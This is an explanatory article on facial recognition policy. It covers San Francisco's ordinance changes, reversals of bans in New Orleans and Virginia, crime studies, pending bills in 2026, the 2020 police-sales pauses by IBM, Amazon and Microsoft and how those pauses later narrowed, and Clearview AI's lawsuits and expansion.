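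Under Proposition E, police no longer have to wait for approval before using a technology, and after the first year they can continue unless the supervisors vote to stop them. The wording of the facial recognition ban did not change, but the chapter of the San Francisco Administrative Code that contains it now does not apply to police cameras and drones that other parts of the code expressly exempt. Police could therefore argue that facial recognition on those cameras is legal. That argument is not strong, since the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, but a clause excluding facial recognition from the exemption would have prevented it.

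Peskin himself sponsored the December 2024 changes, which were mainly meant to reduce paperwork. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors also tightened the reporting requirements. Reports must now give the date and place of each violation of a surveillance policy and cover public complaints about information received from facial recognition.

In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill that would weaken enforcement by making it harder to recover legal fees from the city. He argued that the present rule encourages "baseless but costly lawsuits". EFF replied that residents can seldom sue without a lawyer, and that police will ignore a law that nobody can afford to enforce. On facial recognition, EFF's argument is stronger. The ordinance offers no damages, so legal fees are almost the only money at stake, and a claimant has to win to get them.

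The other proposal, part of a bill more than 350 pages long, would have the city audit its surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF* reported in July 2026 that the supervisors were about to consider it and that Dorsey's bill was still pending. The previous year's audit had criticised how easily law enforcement agencies could claim exemptions and noted that no city body was formally responsible for monitoring surveillance technology.

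### Reversals in New Orleans and Virginia

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council voted 4-2 to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Violent crime had risen since the ban, and the city's leaders wanted police to have more tools. The new rules required officers to get approval for each search and report it to the council.

Police also went beyond the new rules. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that for about two years officers had received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private network whose cameras scanned passers-by for wanted people. The council had authorised searches for particular suspects using still images, not continuous scanning of the public. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025. A rule that covers only the city's own equipment may not cover a system like this, in which a private group owns the cameras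 and sends the results to officers' phones.

Virginia moved from a near-ban to regulated use in a more orderly way. A 2021 law barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it, which a 2022 law did. The software must identify people correctly at least 98 per cent of the time in a NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups, a condition vendors can meet by improving their scores. Police may not use it to track people in public in real time or cite a match as probable cause in a warrant application.

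Both places reconsidered their bans within two years. A later council or legislature can repeal a ban with an ordinary vote, and a rise in crime makes that vote easier to win.

### Do cities that use it have less crime?

Two studies by Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, and colleagues compare American cities where police use facial recognition with those where they do not. The first, published in 2022, found larger racial gaps in arrests where police used it, with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. The second, from 2024, followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted the technology, and that racial gaps in arrests for violent crimes did not grow.

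Neither study is strong evidence, though supporters of a ban can cite the first and opponents the second. The first compared different cities rather than the same cities before and after adoption, so the gaps may have existed before the software. Police forces that buy facial recognition also tend to be large and well funded, and they may differ from others in how they patrol and whom they stop.

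The second study is better designed because it compares changes over time within each city. But police do not adopt technology at random. A force that buys facial recognition may also be buying cameras and number-plate readers or hiring detectives, and any of these could reduce violence. If a city adopts it after an unusually violent year, violence will probably fall somewhat anyway. A tool that police use in a small share of cases also seems unlikely to have a large effect on a city's murder rate by itself.

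Neither study tested bans. Most cities without facial recognition had never banned it, and the second study's data end in 2020, when most of the bans were new or did not yet exist. The best test would compare cities that banned the technology with similar cities that kept it, using records of how often police ran searches, but few police forces publish those records.

### Congress and private business in 2026

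Members of Congress have tried since 2020 to pass a national moratorium. Earlier bills, none of which passed, would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress authorised it, and withheld some grants from states and cities that did not adopt a similar pause. These measures would have dealt with the problem of neighbouring agencies far better than any city could. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reported in September that lawmakers had revived the idea with a bill that would require Congress to explicitly authorise federal biometric systems.

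Local campaigns have turned towards private businesses, which San Francisco's ban did not cover. On 26 May 2026 Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, enacted a law that forbids businesses to collect or sell biometric data such as face scans. Violations can cost a company up to $5,000 a day, according to *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition* (Maung, 2026). The law exempts government agencies, including the police.

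New York City's council is considering similar bills. One would bar shops, arenas and other businesses open to the public from using facial recognition on customers. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes another bill that would cover homes, where some landlords now offer entry by face scan. Campaigners' best-known target is Madison Square Garden, which has used the technology to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it.

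Supporters of the New York bills still fear government surveillance, and worry that immigration authorities could obtain a company's face scans. Shahana Hanif, who sponsors the bill on businesses, acknowledged that this risk is theoretical so far. The danger of a wrongful arrest is more concrete, since a casino's own system led Reno officers to Jason Killinger.

By 14 August 2026, Hanif's bill had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). The bill still needed the backing of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it.

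## Which companies stopped selling to police in 2020, and which went on?

In June 2020, while cities were deciding whether their police could use facial recognition, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of it. They made their announcements within four days, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. The three companies promised quite different things, though news reports tended to group them together. Companies that specialised in police work made no such promises.

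### What the three companies promised

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote on 8 June to five Democratic members of Congress who were working on police reform. In the letter, which Bernoff reproduces in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, he wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", but he did not define "general purpose". He opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, but not for a ban.

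Amazon announced its pause on 10 June in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. It hoped that a year would give Congress time to pass "appropriate rules". Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at a Washington Post event on 11 June that the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

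| Company | What it withdrew | Until when | What the announcement left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | No end date | Systems built for a particular customer |
| Amazon | Police use of its facial recognition | One year | Whether "police" included federal agencies |
| Microsoft | Sales to police departments in the United States | A national law | Federal agencies and foreign police |

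Only IBM's announcement applied to customers other than police. Congress might never meet the condition for ending Microsoft's moratorium, so it could last much longer than Amazon's. Bekker (2020) reported that Matthew Guariglia of the EFF called Microsoft's moratorium a good step but wanted the company to end police sales permanently.

### What they had been selling

Amazon is the only one of the three companies whose product, Rekognition, American police forces are known to have used to search for faces. Orlando had dropped its trial in 2019, but Washington County's deputies were still using Rekognition. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the county paid about $7 a month for its searches.

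The Intercept reported in 2018 that IBM had used the New York Police Department's help to develop video-search software that could sort people by features such as skin colour. Sorting people this way is facial or body analysis rather than identification. IBM had already removed facial recognition from its public cloud service nine months before Krishna's letter.

Smith said that Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to any American police department, so it lost no existing customers by making its promise. The company had already turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

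These accounts come largely from the companies. All three refused to tell BuzzFeed News which police departments had used their facial recognition.

Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A week after Smith's announcement, the ACLU released emails from September 2017 to December 2018 that it had obtained by suing the agency. In November 2017, DEA staff visited a Microsoft office in Virginia for a demonstration. A Microsoft employee followed up with a summary that included "Identify similar faces, develop a face database", and asked about the next step towards a prototype. Smith publicly called for regulation of facial recognition in July 2018, but Microsoft asked the DEA for another meeting that November.

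ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* describes a pilot at the DEA, though BuzzFeed News reported that it was unclear whether anyone had built a prototype. The DEA had apparently not bought the product by November 2018, partly because of criticism of the FBI's use of facial recognition. Smith told Politico that no federal law enforcement agency was using Microsoft's technology. FedScoop reported that, when asked for a firm promise about future sales, he committed only to not providing the technology where it would lead to bias.

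### Why in June 2020?

IBM and Microsoft connected their decisions to the protests. Krishna's letter named George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, and Smith said recent events called for the company to do more. Amazon did not say why it was acting then (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*).

Campaigners thought their own work had been decisive. The ACLU (2020) pointed to the coalition it had led against Amazon's police sales since 2018. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* also credits investors and the audits by Buolamwini and Raji. These groups had an interest in claiming success, but they were probably right in part, because the companies withdrew the product that campaigners had attacked for two years and kept selling police other products, such as cloud storage and office software.

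The protests better explain the timing. Amazon had rejected the same demands in 2018 and 2019. According to its 2022 proxy statement, it was still consulting police customers in early 2020 about new contract terms for their use of Rekognition, so it probably had not yet planned to suspend that use.

Employees had also pressed for change. Hundreds at Amazon had signed the 2018 letter to Bezos, and in the week of the announcements more than 250 at Microsoft asked the company to end its contracts with Seattle's police. But Amazon had not done what the letter asked for two years, so the letter alone cannot explain its change of policy.

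The companies gave up little revenue by stopping. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* cites TechCrunch's suggestion that facial recognition earned IBM little if any revenue. Bernoff thought IBM was combining a moral position with a practical wish to avoid lawsuits and boycotts. The small sales help explain why the companies were willing to give up the business, but not why they did so that week, since sales had been small all along.

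Amazon and Microsoft also said they wanted a federal law, which their critics took to mean a weak one. According to Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future dismissed Amazon's pause as a public relations stunt and predicted that the company would spend the year lobbying for rules that suited it.

The ACLU had more reason to suspect Microsoft, which was already backing state bills. Matt Cagle, the ACLU lawyer who had helped draft San Francisco's ordinance, called on the company to stop promoting laws, including a California bill, that would "legitimize and expand" police use. Washington State had passed a similar law in March 2020, sponsored by a state senator who worked for Microsoft. It required public reports, human review of important decisions and, in most cases, a warrant for ongoing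 surveillance. The law restricted police in ways that most states did not, but it also explicitly approved searches that the ACLU wanted to stop.

Smith suggested that he did not want Microsoft to stay out of the market for good. He warned that if all the "responsible companies" left it to others, this would not necessarily serve the country or its Black citizens.

### How Amazon's pause narrowed

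Congress passed no law in the year that Amazon had allowed. On 18 May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely, a decision that the ACLU (2021) described as covering sales "to law enforcement". Amazon's own description is narrower. The service terms that AWS updated on 11 May 2026 still contain a moratorium, but it applies only to:

- Rekognition's face comparison feature, not its other image analysis
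- use by "police departments", a term that the moratorium clause does not define
- use in connection with criminal investigations, with an exception for finding or identifying missing persons

Amazon added these limits soon after the announcement. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms and found the wording about criminal investigations from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. By then many people had taken the promise to be broader. EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020), for example, describes Amazon as barring "law enforcement agencies" in general.

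The difference became important in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition in Project Tyr. The Justice Department's summary mentioned finding nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information", but not facial recognition. Cagle said supplying the department with the software would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken its promise. Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation and that any suggestion it had relaxed the moratorium was false.

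Amazon's denial is consistent with the evidence. Rekognition has separate functions for recognising objects and comparing faces, and nobody has shown that the FBI used face comparison in this project. But Computer Weekly also asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, and Amazon did not answer directly.

Amazon's terms suggest that its moratorium may not apply to every police agency. They include separate rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. The agency must train its staff, have a person examine the evidence independently before acting on a match, and tell the public how it uses the software. It also needs a court order or similar independent review to follow someone over a sustained period, except in emergencies. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium already stopped every such agency. They could be left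 over from before the moratorium, when Amazon began writing them, but it has kept them for six years.

Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British employment case that police there were running Rekognition on millions of mugshots. Amazon denied breaching the moratorium. Biometric Update had not verified Forrest's documents when it reported the dispute in *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

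In November 2026, The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photos of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the military told Amazon about the upload in early 2024 and wanted to use Rekognition. It reportedly used the software to look for hostages and terrorism suspects. The military declined to comment on its contracts. Even if the report is accurate, Amazon did not break the terms of its moratorium, which cover police departments but not armies.

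AWS told The Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. This may also make the police moratorium hard to enforce, because Amazon has to detect a violation before it can cut off the customer. Amazon charges for Rekognition by the type of analysis, so it could presumably notice face comparisons on an account it knew belonged to a police department. It would find this much harder if a contractor ran the searches.

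### IBM's work for the British government

IBM's promise has fared worst. In August 2020, two months after Krishna's letter, IBM took a £7 million British government contract to supply a police data platform. The platform would let officers search for matches using the Police National Database's biometric algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*.

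A larger contract followed on 28 June 2023. The award notice from the Home Office (2023), Britain's interior ministry, lists five stages, beginning with fingerprints and ending with "Facial matching for law enforcement". The notice gave a value of £65.7 million, later corrected to £54.7 million. The initial term runs until 2028, with options for three more years.

Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that in September 2020 IBM described one-to-many systems as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. The British platform is a one-to-many system. IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti said the contract was consistent with the 2020 commitment because the platform did not offer general purpose facial recognition or serve mass surveillance. He said it would compare suspects with stored photos and could not take in video.

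Mufti's distinction is real, since a system without video cannot scan a crowd. The notice also describes integrating matching software into a platform, so it does not establish that IBM wrote the face algorithm. But if IBM's promise allows searches with still photos, it allows the kind of search that led to Robert Williams being jailed. Krishna's letter disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, according to TechSpot.

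### Microsoft's terms today

Microsoft's condition has not been met, and its restriction remains in place. The *Transparency note* for its face service forbids use "by or for" a police department in the United States, so a contractor may not run searches on the police's behalf either. Customers must agree to this when they set up the service.

Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* refers to a "state or local police department", which still leaves the gap for federal agencies that the ACLU identified in 2020. In 2024 Microsoft added a rule for Azure OpenAI, its service for accessing OpenAI's models. The rule bars police worldwide from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

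### Clearview AI

Other suppliers kept selling to police, as *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* noted at the time. The search that led to Williams's arrest used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing, so the three withdrawals would not have prevented it. Clearview AI, a New York start-up founded in 2017, alarmed campaigners most.

Clearview built its gallery by scraping, which means using software to copy photos in bulk from websites, including Facebook and YouTube. An officer who uploads a probe image gets back similar faces and links to the pages where they appeared, which often reveal a name. Anyone with a photo online could be in the gallery, even if they had never been arrested or held a driving licence.

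The New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020. The company then had more than three billion photos, and over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. It gave individual officers free trials, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge. BuzzFeed News reported that by February, more than 20 users associated with the DEA had run about 2,000 searches. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a report that the Secret Service ran about 5,600 searches.

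Clearview owned its software and gallery, so it did not need Amazon's or Microsoft's face services. It also had no shoppers or office-software customers to offend. Police were its main market, so it would have lost most of its business if it had stopped selling to them, whereas one Oregon county paid Amazon only $7 a month. If anything, the withdrawals left Clearview with fewer potential competitors.

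The ACLU and several community groups sued Clearview in an Illinois court on 28 May 2020. Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, the templates used for matching. Under a settlement in May 2022, Clearview agreed to these terms:

- It may never give most private companies or individuals access to its faceprint database, anywhere in the United States.
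- It may not sell access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years.
- Illinois residents can ask it to block their faces from search results, and it had to spend $50,000 advertising this.
- It may not offer officers free trials without their employers' approval.

Clearview could still sell to police in the other 49 states and to federal agencies. The Illinois sales ban expires in May 2027.

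In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of separate class actions against Clearview. The company could not afford a large payment, so it gave the people in its face database a 23 per cent stake, worth about $52 million at the valuation used. They will receive more if Clearview prospers.

Foreign regulators have been harsher on Clearview. Australia's regulator ordered the company in 2021 to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete those it had. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. The company has argued that these countries' laws do not apply to it, but a British appeal tribunal rejected a version of that argument in October 2025.

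Clearview has grown regardless, and its gallery now has more than 60 billion images, about 20 times as many as in 2020. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $3.75 million contract with the company in September 2025, and Customs and Border Protection arranged a year's access for $225,000 in early 2026. Biometric Update reported that the State Department has also moved to buy licences for police in Colombia.
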